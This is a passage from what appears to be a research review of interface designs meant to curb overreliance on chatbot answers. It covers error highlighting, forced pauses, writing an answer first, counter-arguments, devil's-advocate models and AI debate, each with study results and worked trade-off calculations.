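| Checks that led to the right judgement | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The list clearly saved effort, and people found the work less demanding. The improvement in judgement could be due to chance. Both versions used scores from the same method, so the advantage came largely from how U-Lens selected and presented the doubtful passages. The experiment had no group without marks, so it does not show how much either version would help compared with plain text.

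No single unit of text is right for marking every kind of error. In an earlier study by Mei and colleagues, 12 people marked whatever they doubted in AI-written texts, including single dates, whole paragraphs, and places where two sentences did not fit together. One text reported an observation in 1054 and later gave 1968 as the year of the first detection. A tool that scores each word separately could rate both dates as plausible and miss the conflict.

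People's preferences are a poor guide to how much of an answer to mark. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase according to its factuality score. The researchers wrote the answers and scores by hand, and they measured preferences and trust, not whether people made better decisions. At Accenture, colouring the apparently correct text as well as the doubtful parts slowed people down.

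### Whether readers treat unmarked text as verified

A reader who sees three sentences marked in red may conclude that the rest of the answer is safe, which is partly reasonable. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and a detector marks 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. Of the 830 unmarked claims, only 20 are wrong, so the error rate in unmarked text is 2.4%, compared with 10% across all claims. The reader will trust the unmarked text too much if they treat 2.4% as zero, or if the detector is much worse than they think.

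Whether this cancels the benefit of the marks depends on how many errors the detector misses. Suppose the reader would find 30% of errors unaided and half of those with a mark:

| Errors found out of 100 | Detector marks 80% of errors | Detector marks 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| No marks shown | 30 | 30 |
| Marks shown, reader still examines unmarked text | 40 + 6 = 46 | 20 + 18 = 38 |
| Marks shown, reader ignores unmarked text | 40 | 20 |

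A reader who checks only the marked parts finds more errors with the better detector than with no marks, but fewer with the worse one. In this example, the marks must cover at least 60% of errors for this reader to find as many as they would without marks.

Some detectors pass that threshold on test material. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector built on GPT-5-mini at least partly marked 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as errors. Of the passages it missed, 64% had been wrongly labelled as errors. Excluding those, the detector missed roughly one error in nine. The marks often had the wrong boundaries, though. Marks that were too short left out 31 words on average, so part of an error could remain in text that looked safe.

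There is little evidence on how readers treat unmarked text, but *QE4PE* (2025) offers some from a study of translators. Professionals corrected machine translations from English into Dutch or Italian, with or without marks on likely errors. The most accurate marks were based on corrections by three other translators. Dutch translators who saw these marks changed about 6% of the unmarked text, while those who worked without marks changed about 11% of the same text. Both groups made about as many changes to the text that was marked for the first group, so the marks mainly reduced changes to the rest.

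The Italian translators, by contrast, made more changes everywhere when they saw marks, including in the unmarked text, where the share they changed rose from about 3% to 8%. Only three translators worked in each language with each type of mark, although the pattern was consistent within each language. Ratings of the finished translations differed little with and without marks, so the Dutch translators may mostly have skipped unnecessary changes.

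Marks that make an answer seem reliable carry a clearer risk. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. The highlights show where a fact came from but not whether the reasoning is right. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge each answer to a set of arithmetic and reading questions, and half of the answers were wrong.

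With highlights, participants took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They accepted 84.5% of right answers, up from 78.8%, but caught only 54.8% of wrong ones, down from 72.2%. At those rates, highlights increase the total number of correct judgements only if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. A good model would easily meet that condition, and its users would save time, but they would also miss more of its wrong answers.

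## Making users wait or decide first

A forced pause gives users no information about the answer, so unlike confidence labels and highlights, it doesn't need software that can identify doubtful answers. It can only help people use what they already know or give them time to look something up. Designers can put the pause before or after the answer appears, and they can fill it with a task, such as having users write down their own answer first.

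Much of the case for these designs comes from one experiment, which researchers ran before chatbots were in wide use.

### Choosing ingredients with a fallible assistant

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the decisions of 199 US adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. In most versions, a simulated AI suggested a swap and gave its reasons. The researchers made a quarter of its suggestions wrong by having it replace an ingredient other than the one with the most carbohydrate.

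Two versions showed the suggestion at once, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was low. Three others used cognitive forcing:

- In the timed wait, people saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- In the decide-first version, people made both choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- In the on-request version, the suggestion stayed hidden until people clicked a button.

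A sixth version had no AI. The table combines the two immediate versions into one group and the three cognitive forcing versions into another, as the researchers did in their main analysis.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient the AI named | – | 64% | 48% |
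| All questions: found the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance when people chose what to remove (p = .003). But people who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people who had no AI. When the researchers counted both choices together, the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

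Performance across all questions barely changed, so the gain on wrong suggestions probably came with a loss on right ones. The paper does not list results for right suggestions, but they can be roughly estimated from the table because three-quarters of the suggestions were right. People found the ingredient to remove about 72% of the time when they saw a right suggestion at once, and about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, these rates would give 66% correct choices without cognitive forcing and 63% with it. Cognitive forcing would produce more correct choices only if more than about a fifth of the suggestions were wrong.

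### What the wait did on its own

This experiment cannot show whether the 30-second wait worked, although people sometimes cite it as evidence for timed delays. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three cognitive forcing designs and published no separate figures for any of them. Each design had only about 44 users, who each saw three wrong suggestions. The wait may have helped as much as deciding first, or the other two designs may have produced nearly all of the benefit.

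The researchers included the wait because earlier work had found that people made more accurate decisions with a slower algorithm. They expected people to form their own guess during the 30 seconds and then compare it with the suggestion. That would make the wait a weaker version of deciding first, since people don't have to spend the time guessing.

### Who disliked the designs, and who gained

Participants rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex than the immediate ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing designs less (3.72 against 3.91) and were less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but both of these differences could be due to chance.

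The stronger evidence of a trade-off is that people handled the AI's wrong suggestions best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people find designs that make them think harder less acceptable. But participants rated each version after using it, so this correlation could also arise because people who had just caught the AI in several mistakes had good reason to trust it less.

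The researchers also measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them at the median to see whether both halves benefited equally. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the upper half (p = .002). In the lower half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

This difference is less clear than it looks. On the choice of what to remove, both halves improved substantially, the upper from 8% to 29% and the lower from 9% to 26%. The researchers tested each half separately, which does not establish that one gained more than the other. Their concern is still reasonable, because a remedy that works mainly for people who already like to think things through would do little to protect others from over-trust.

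Among the half of participants who most enjoy thinking, trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with cognitive forcing, and willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. The other half's ratings did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might accept stricter designs.

### A slower chatbot

A chatbot can make people wait by answering slowly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 regular AI users in the United States work with GPT-4o on three short tasks. Some people wrote new material, such as a slogan, and others gave advice, such as how to improve a reply to a friend. The first word of each response appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and until then people saw only a pulsing cursor.

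Waiting 20 seconds instead of 2 did not measurably change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied and pasted.

The length of the wait affected how people judged the answers. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The 2-second group also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did. The same model wrote all the answers. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly.

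The researchers asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. Sixty-three said it made little or no difference, and 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they used the time productively, such as by rereading the instructions or planning the next question. Twelve changed how they prompted, and one of them explained, "I tried to minimize the number of prompts per task because I got annoyed". That person probably asked fewer follow-up questions, and people in the car experiment discovered that a number was wrong by asking such questions.

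These tasks had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether people catch more errors when they wait. But it does show how a delay might backfire, since users who think a slow answer was more carefully considered may see less reason to check it. The message that Buçinca and colleagues displayed, "AI is processing the image", could give the same impression. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues warn that artificial delays can amount to deception when users cannot tell them from real computation. They recommend disclosing the delays or letting users control them.

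Users may also be getting used to waiting. Models that reason at length before answering can take 20 seconds or more, so a short artificial delay might not stand out enough to prompt any thought.

### Starting without the chatbot

Deciding first gives people a task during the wait. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested a long version of this with 393 people in the United States. Each person played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in exchange for dropping lawsuits. They read seven documents of varying relevance and reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. A chatbot based on GPT-4o could answer questions about the documents. Some people could use it only for the first third of the time, some only for the last third, some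 throughout, and some not at all.

Half had 10 minutes, which pilot tests had shown to be too little, and half had 30. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a document's trustworthiness, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented facts.

| Average essay score | Chatbot at the start | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot at the end | No chatbot |
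|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had to wait for the chatbot did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. Those who waited did better when they had 30 minutes, but none of the differences between individual groups was significant. The effect of access did depend on the time available (p < .001), which supports the reversal, but the claim that starting alone is better when time allows is still tentative.

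The contents of the essays suggest why extra time helped some people more than others. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not given the writer. People who started alone wrote about two more of these arguments with 30 minutes than with 10, while those who had the chatbot from the start wrote almost no more.

When people had 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, and made about as many arguments. This benefit comes from consulting a model after forming a view, and a tool that only made people trust the model less would not produce it.

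However, the chatbot was accurate as far as the researchers could tell, so nobody had to reject a false statement. The experiment measured whether people think for themselves, which may help them notice errors but is a different skill. Its 20-minute delay was also far longer than any chatbot company is likely to impose.

AI output can influence people less if they see other evidence first. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of user reviews, the summaries swayed people most when they read them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion after seeing the summary. This protects them from a bad summary but would also make them ignore a good one.

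Deciding first does not always prevent overreliance. In the logic experiment described earlier, all participants answered alone before seeing GPT-4o's advice, but they still often followed harmful advice.

### Writing first when the model's text is wrong

People can combine their own words with a model's when writing text, whereas on a multiple-choice question they must choose between their own answer and the model's. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* with 34 employees of a large company. Each employee prepared replies to eight questions about matters such as parental leave and travel. The screen showed the policy document and a suggested reply from an older language model, and four of the eight suggestions were hallucinated.

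The researchers assigned each person to one of three designs and used it for half of that person's questions. The first group had to write a reply before seeing the suggestion. The second had to read the policy document before seeing the rest of the task. For the third, software highlighted the passages in the document that most resembled the suggestion.

None of the cognitive forcing designs significantly reduced the harm from hallucinated suggestions. On a scale based on six yes-or-no questions, replies averaged 5.77 when the suggestion was sound and 4.34 when it was hallucinated.

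There was little overreliance to reduce, though. People used material from 92% of the sound suggestions but only 13% of the hallucinated ones, probably because the correct policy was in front of them. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The study is more informative about how deciding first can fail. One person, asked about benefits after retirement, first wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the model's hallucinated suggestion, they replaced this with a confident false statement that the customer must sign up for benefits with a new employer. Other people kept their correct answer but added the model's wrong one. For example, one person replied to a question about hotels by saying that the customer could "of course" use the company credit card for personal travel, then told them to book with a personal card.

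Making people write first on some questions may also lead them to rely more on the model for the others. On questions without this requirement, the write-first group used the model's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the highlighting group when highlights were off. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people found writing first tiring and compensated by relying on the model when they could. This is plausible, but the difference was not significant (p = .09), and each group had only about 11 people.

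In one design from Chen and Gero's writing experiment, users had to draft a response before the chatbot would reply. The chatbot then commented on the draft and built on it instead of offering a finished alternative. This might discourage people from pasting in the chatbot's answer after writing their own, but the researchers did not test for errors.

### Time pressure, rewards and "cognitive surrender"

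If people accept wrong answers because they are in a hurry, giving them more time should help. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments relevant to this idea. The paper uses the term "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

Their participants answered seven questions from a test in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation, to others.

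In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions and followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, though about half of its answers were wrong.

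In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants were offered 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and were told after each question whether they had got it right. In the table, the chatbot columns cover people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, and the last column covers one question that everyone answered without it.

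| Share of answers correct | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.0% | 20.4% | 46.9% |
| 30-second limit | 71.3% | 12.1% | 32.6% |
| No reward or feedback | 77.2% | 26.8% | 42.4% |
| Reward and feedback | 84.8% | 40.6% | 64.2% |

The time limit made people less accurate in every column, partly because the researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong. But among people who consulted the chatbot, it did not clearly change how often they followed wrong answers (74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it). In a combined analysis of all the experiments, however, the limit made people less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one.

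The people without a time limit matter most to a designer considering a forced pause. They could already think for as long as they liked, so a pause would have given them no extra time, and they still followed three out of four wrong answers.

Rewards and feedback worked much better. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, up from 20.0%, and followed 92.2% of the right ones, up from 87.6%. They became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just warier. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and did worse on those questions than people without the chatbot.

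Shaw and Nave always combined the reward with the feedback, so their experiment does not show which of them mattered. The feedback would be hard to reproduce in ordinary use. Someone who learns immediately that the chatbot has misled them will be more careful with the next question, but a person who asks about a contract or a symptom may not find out for months, if ever.

"Surrender" may also be too strong a word. Chatbots usually do well on short puzzles, and participants had no reason to suspect that this one had hidden instructions to give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more reliable system can be sensible.

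As in the nutrition experiment, the chatbot's wrong answers harmed some people more than others. Across the three experiments, they did more harm to people who trusted AI more, and less to people who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored well on a short reasoning test.

### A pause after the answer

No published trial appears to have tested the effect of an enforced wait alone after a chatbot's answer using both right and wrong answers and a comparison group that does not have to wait.

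The closest test of forced pauses as a remedy for over-trust in language models is an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), in which an AI recommended an answer for each decision. When users' trust in the AI rose above 8 out of 10, they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the recommendation before they could make a final choice. This reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate. When trust fell below 5, users saw the message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the recommendation, which did not help.

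The pause after the advice was for people who trusted the AI too readily, while the one before it was meant to win over people who trusted it too little. Because these aims were opposite, the results do not show that a pause works after the advice but not before it. The system also had to track how much each user trusted it from one decision to the next, which an ordinary chatbot does not do.

A pause after the answer may work better because the user has something specific to examine. The answer is already on the screen, so the user cannot mistake the delay for careful thought by the model. If the pause blocks copying, it also interrupts the habit of pasting whole paragraphs unread, and a person who knows the subject might then notice a wrong date.

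But people may not think during a pause. They can pick up their phone or open another tab during a countdown, and according to usability guidelines, attention drifts after about 10 seconds. Chen and Gero considered making people wait a long time for each response, but dropped the idea because it seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment.

Even a thoughtful pause may not be enough to prevent overreliance. Liu and colleagues found long voluntary pauses before typing to the chatbot only in groups with high overreliance. Those people may have needed another source more than they needed time. Showing the relevant passage of a source during the pause would address this, but an experiment would then have to separate the effect of the passage from that of the wait.

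The time users lose to pauses also depends on how often the pauses appear. Suppose a chatbot adds a 10-second pause to each of 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong, and this reduces the share of wrong answers that people follow from 64% to 48%, as the three nutrition designs did together. The pauses would prevent about five mistakes and take 2 hours and 47 minutes in total, or about 35 minutes for each mistake prevented. That could be worthwhile for drug doses but annoying for recipes.

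Several researchers therefore propose using such measures selectively. Buçinca and colleagues would use them only where they are likely to improve the decision, Ashktorab and colleagues would use them when the model is not highly confident, and Ibrahim and colleagues would use them at "critical decision points". If users had to pause only on the 121 answers flagged by the example detector described earlier, the pauses would take about 20 minutes in total and still prevent about four of the five mistakes.

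## Making users consider counter-arguments

Unlike a pause, a counter-argument gives people a specific reason to doubt an answer. A system can show an argument against its own answer, make the user write one, or ask the user to identify the answer's assumptions.

If a model advises someone to repay a mortgage early, the system might add that the money could earn more in a savings account. It might instead require the user to type a reason against repaying before continuing. Or it might prompt the user to look for assumptions behind the advice, and the user might notice the assumption that the bank charges no fee for early repayment.

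### The "consider the opposite" experiments

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Their two experiments, with 150 people, examined how people judge new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. A fixed warning on a chatbot is more like the instruction to be fair.

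Considering counter-arguments may work by making people less sure rather than better at judging. According to the review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people may split the difference between their first view and the alternative, or they may feel more uncertain and choose a middle position. Either response would help someone who is too sure of a wrong answer but harm someone who is rightly sure of a correct one.

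The effects can also be small and inconsistent. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants who started from a high anchor (a first figure that pulls later judgements towards it) rated a supplier's cost at 6.21 on average, compared with 5.75 among those who had also considered the opposite. Considering the opposite did not significantly change their ratings of the supplier's service.

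People may not have to write the counter-arguments themselves. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, had people read about a study and then told them it was invented. In one version, people next read three arguments for the opposite conclusion and spent time thinking about them. According to *Enhancing misinformation correction*, a 2024 follow-up, this technique outperforms an older one in which people explain both possible conclusions themselves before reading. But these participants already knew the study was false, whereas chatbot users don't know which answers are wrong and so may also believe a counter-argument to a correct answer.

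### Questions about an AI's plan

Some AI tools produce a step-by-step plan before writing a long text. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan help people notice errors in it. In their study, 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States each reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans and carried it over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one had irrelevant steps.

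Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. What they did next depended on their group:

- The assumptions group (45 people) chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, either by picking from a list or by writing their own answer.
- The what-if group (50 people) chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
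- The combined group (59 people) answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- The comparison group (60 people) clicked a "Proceed" button.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error. They counted accepting a faulty draft as overreliance and rejecting a sound one as underreliance.

The assumptions group had the lowest rates of both. It overrelied significantly less than the what-if group (p = .008), but no group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore supports asking about assumptions instead of "what if" more strongly than it supports asking any question at all. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance".

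A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. Its published accuracy figures are 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the combined group, 52% for the comparison group and 58% for the what-if group, the reverse of the order in the raw data. It also shows higher accuracy on the faulty drafts, although people actually did worse on those. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted mistakes instead of correct judgements. If so, the adjusted figures are 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%. Even with this correction, the paper gives conflicting results for the most important comparison, between the assumptions question and no question. One test gives p = .002, and another, which adjusts for the number of comparisons, gives p = .33.

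Overall mental load did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .39). People found the assumptions question itself less demanding than the two questions together (p = .01), but not significantly less demanding than the "what if" question alone.

Ghosh and colleagues think the assumptions question worked best because each step of a plan already contains assumptions, so a reader only has to compare them with the task. A what-if question requires the reader to imagine a different plan and trace its consequences. The researchers also interviewed 12 other people as they worked. One had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it. When asked about assumptions, this person went back to a particular step and noticed that it relied on information missing from the source material. Another described the what-if question as "more mental work than I expected".

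Another possible explanation is that people benefited from getting specific information about the plan. GPT-4o wrote a separate list of possible assumptions for each step, while the what-if question followed a fixed template. A list written for a faulty step could have drawn attention to the fault. If so, a what-if question with equally specific content might have done just as well.

Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but answering both did not significantly reduce overreliance. They could earn a bonus for good feedback, which gave them more reason to look for faults than most people have when they ask a chatbot for a draft.

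### Critiques and devil's advocates

A model can supply objections instead of questioning the user. In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), Sarkar, who also worked on the plan experiment, argued that AI should act as a "provocateur" that critiques people's work.

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 spreadsheet users to shortlist either charity grants or films, using ranking criteria suggested by an AI. Half of them also received a critique of one or two sentences with each suggestion. For example, the critique of a criterion based on grant size was that a larger grant might not do more good.

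People who saw critiques produced more varied shortlists, though the differences could be due to chance. The typical similarity between two people's lists, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without for the grants, and 0.55 with and 0.77 without for the films. Critiques did not significantly affect trust or how much people said they had reflected, but in interviews, participants described how a critique had made them reconsider a criterion. The task had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether critiques help people catch errors.

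A devil's advocate argues against a position whether or not it is wrong. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 this role in an experiment with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a separate statistical model. GPT-3.5 argued against either that model's prediction or the group's majority view. In some groups it only posed three challenges at the start, and in others it replied throughout the discussion.

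Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the statistical model and replied throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate (p = .047). The gain was about 0.14 standard deviations, and it was the only significant result among 12 comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. No version significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions.

The conditions should have favoured a devil's advocate, because the statistical model was right about only 56% of the defendants in the pool from which the researchers drew the cases. An objection to its advice was therefore justified nearly half the time. A good chatbot is right more often, so a devil's advocate that objected to its every answer would usually be wrong.

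The most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest of all the groups. They also rated the usefulness of what their teammates told them at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues suggest that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. Some people also lost patience when GPT-3.5 repeated itself, and one told the group to "Let the devil dance by its own".

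Whether people put up with the extra work depends partly on whether they see a benefit. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a study of groups with unequal power, in which a language model acted as devil's advocate. One junior member felt less isolated because someone else had a different opinion too. Another thought it was better to decide without the AI and save energy if the outcome would be the same.

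### Explanations for and against a claim

The main objection to all these designs is that a fluent argument against a true answer can mislead people, just as a fluent argument for a false one can. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the clearest evidence on this. In the study, 80 people each judged 20 claims, half of them true, taken from a game in which players write statements that are hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten relevant passages from Wikipedia. A third read an explanation in which ChatGPT said whether the claim was true. A fourth read two explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it, without being told which one ChatGPT favoured. A fifth saw both the passages and the single explanation, and did not do significantly better than the group that saw the passages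 alone.

ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The first two rows of the table split the claims by whether that verdict was right. The last row applies the same rates to a model that is right 90% of the time.

| Share of judgements that were correct | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | One explanation | Explanations for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims ChatGPT got right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% |
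| Claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% |
| All claims, if the model is right 90% of the time | 60% | 77% | 82% | 71% |

Showing people an explanation for each side of a claim reduced overreliance. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% (p = .009), but on the claims it got right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73% (p = .008). Two explanations therefore lead to more correct judgements than one only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. People also did no better with two explanations than with the Wikipedia passages, although reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 for a single explanation.

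This can go wrong, as it did with one claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated the false ranking as fact, and its argument against gave the true one. Readers had no source to check these two confident statements against, and some chose the wrong one.

In about 42% of their comments, people said they had relied on which side was more convincing. In another 27%, they noticed that both sides had reached the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for a false claim when the researchers told it to, which gave readers a useful clue. A newer model that follows instructions more reliably might not give them that clue.

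The design also changed two things at once, adding an opposing case and removing ChatGPT's verdict. A chatbot could instead give its answer and then the best objection to it. People would probably accept more of its right answers, but perhaps more of its wrong ones too.

### A debate between two models

A debate lets each side reply to the other, which might expose weak arguments that would go unchallenged in two separate explanations. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on factual claims about COVID-19, such as how well cloth masks block the virus compared with surgical ones. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptical of those views. They judged each claim, then either watched two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides or talked to a single copy that argued for a randomly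 chosen side. Both formats lasted three rounds, and participants could ask questions.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was clear among people with mainstream views but could be due to chance among sceptics.

The results for the single adviser are a direct test of how well a fluent case works for and against the truth. The table gives the share of people who were right after talking to it:

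| | Person was right at first | Person was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the true answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Adviser argued for the false answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

When the adviser disagreed with people, it won over more than three-quarters of those who were wrong, but also more than half of those who were right. It was better at persuading people of the truth, but not by enough to make routine opposition safe. Suppose 100 people have read a chatbot's answers and 90 of them now believe the right thing. If an adviser argued against all of them with the same success, about 46 would switch to a wrong belief and seven or eight to a right one. A devil's advocate might convince fewer people if it were clearly labelled, or if they met it only after getting a good answer. But to help more people than it misled, it would have to be far less persuasive with people who are right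 than with people who are wrong.

Debate reduces this danger because someone also defends the true answer. Among participants with mainstream views, about 13% of those who were right at first ended up wrong after a debate, while about 43% of those who were wrong at first ended up right.

However, the comparison with a single adviser favours debate, because the researchers made the adviser argue for the false answer about half the time. Combining the table's cells shows that people were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the true answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the false one. At those rates, a single adviser would match the 70.1% that people achieved with debate if it were right about 70% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time. As in the fact-checking experiment, showing both sides improves people's accuracy when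 the model is unreliable and reduces it when the model is reliable.

Each session also took about 11 minutes. Few people would spend that long on an ordinary chatbot answer, though they might on a decision about surgery.

### False balance on settled questions

Showing two sides can mislead users through false balance, which means presenting two positions as if they had similar support when the evidence strongly favours one. If a parent asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, a good answer is that large studies have found no link. A system that must follow every answer with an equally long counter-argument would then have to make a case for a link. A parent who had no doubts before might conclude that scientists are divided.

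Readers' tendency to settle midway between two views makes this worry more serious. A reader who moves halfway towards the other side becomes better informed if the two sides are about equally strong, but worse informed if one is nearly certain to be wrong.

Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that false balance can mislead even confident people, though the study did not set out to measure this. Among participants who were at least 70% sure of their first judgement, debate turned 13.1% of the right judgements wrong and 33.3% of the wrong ones right. If 95 out of 100 people start out right about a settled question, those rates would leave only about 84 right. The true loss would probably be smaller, because the researchers had chosen claims for which a false version sounded plausible, and the evidence on vaccine safety is much more one-sided. It is still worrying that the results point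 to a loss when nearly everyone starts out right.

One proposed reply is to show evidence in proportion to its strength. On vaccines and autism, the system would describe the large studies first and at length, then mention the claim of a link and explain why researchers reject it. The user would still see the claim, which could be useful to someone who has met it elsewhere, but wouldn't think scientists were evenly divided over it.

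The right proportion of evidence for each side can be hard to determine. On vaccine safety, a system can draw on reviews by health authorities, but on a new or obscure question it may have only the model's own judgement. A model that is confidently wrong about the answer will probably be wrong about the balance of evidence too. Counting sources doesn't solve this, since one careful trial can outweigh a dozen weak studies. Neither the fact-checking experiment nor the debate experiment tested proportional evidence, so it is unclear whether readers would take in the proportions or just remember the most vivid argument.

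Asking users to check an answer's assumptions avoids some of the problem, because they don't have to argue for a false claim. For example, the system might ask a parent to consider whether a general answer about vaccine safety applies to a child with a severe allergy. That is sensible to check and doesn't cast doubt on the overall evidence.

### Compulsory questions and optional challenge buttons

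A "Challenge this answer" button could show counter-arguments only to people who want them. This would spare everyone else the delay and the risk of being talked out of a correct answer. But the people most at risk of overreliance are those who don't doubt the answer, and they have no reason to press the button. In the experiment with source links described earlier, most people never opened a link.

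Even people who use the button may use it on the wrong answers. The fact-checking results give a rough idea of how selective they would have to be. Explanations for and against gained 21 correct judgements per 100 wrong answers and lost 14 per 100 right ones. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the button does more good than harm only if

21 × 0.10 × (share of wrong answers challenged) > 14 × 0.90 × (share of right answers challenged)

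People would therefore have to press it more than six times as often on wrong answers as on right ones. This seems unlikely without help, because Steyvers and colleagues found that readers can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them.

A compulsory question reaches people who have no doubts, and it may lead them to do more than the minimum. In the plan experiment, people in the assumptions group had to examine only one step of each plan but examined several on average. But a few of the people interviewed found the assumptions question annoying or redundant when the AI's reasoning was already clear. If a question appeared on every answer, people could also start clicking through it without thinking.

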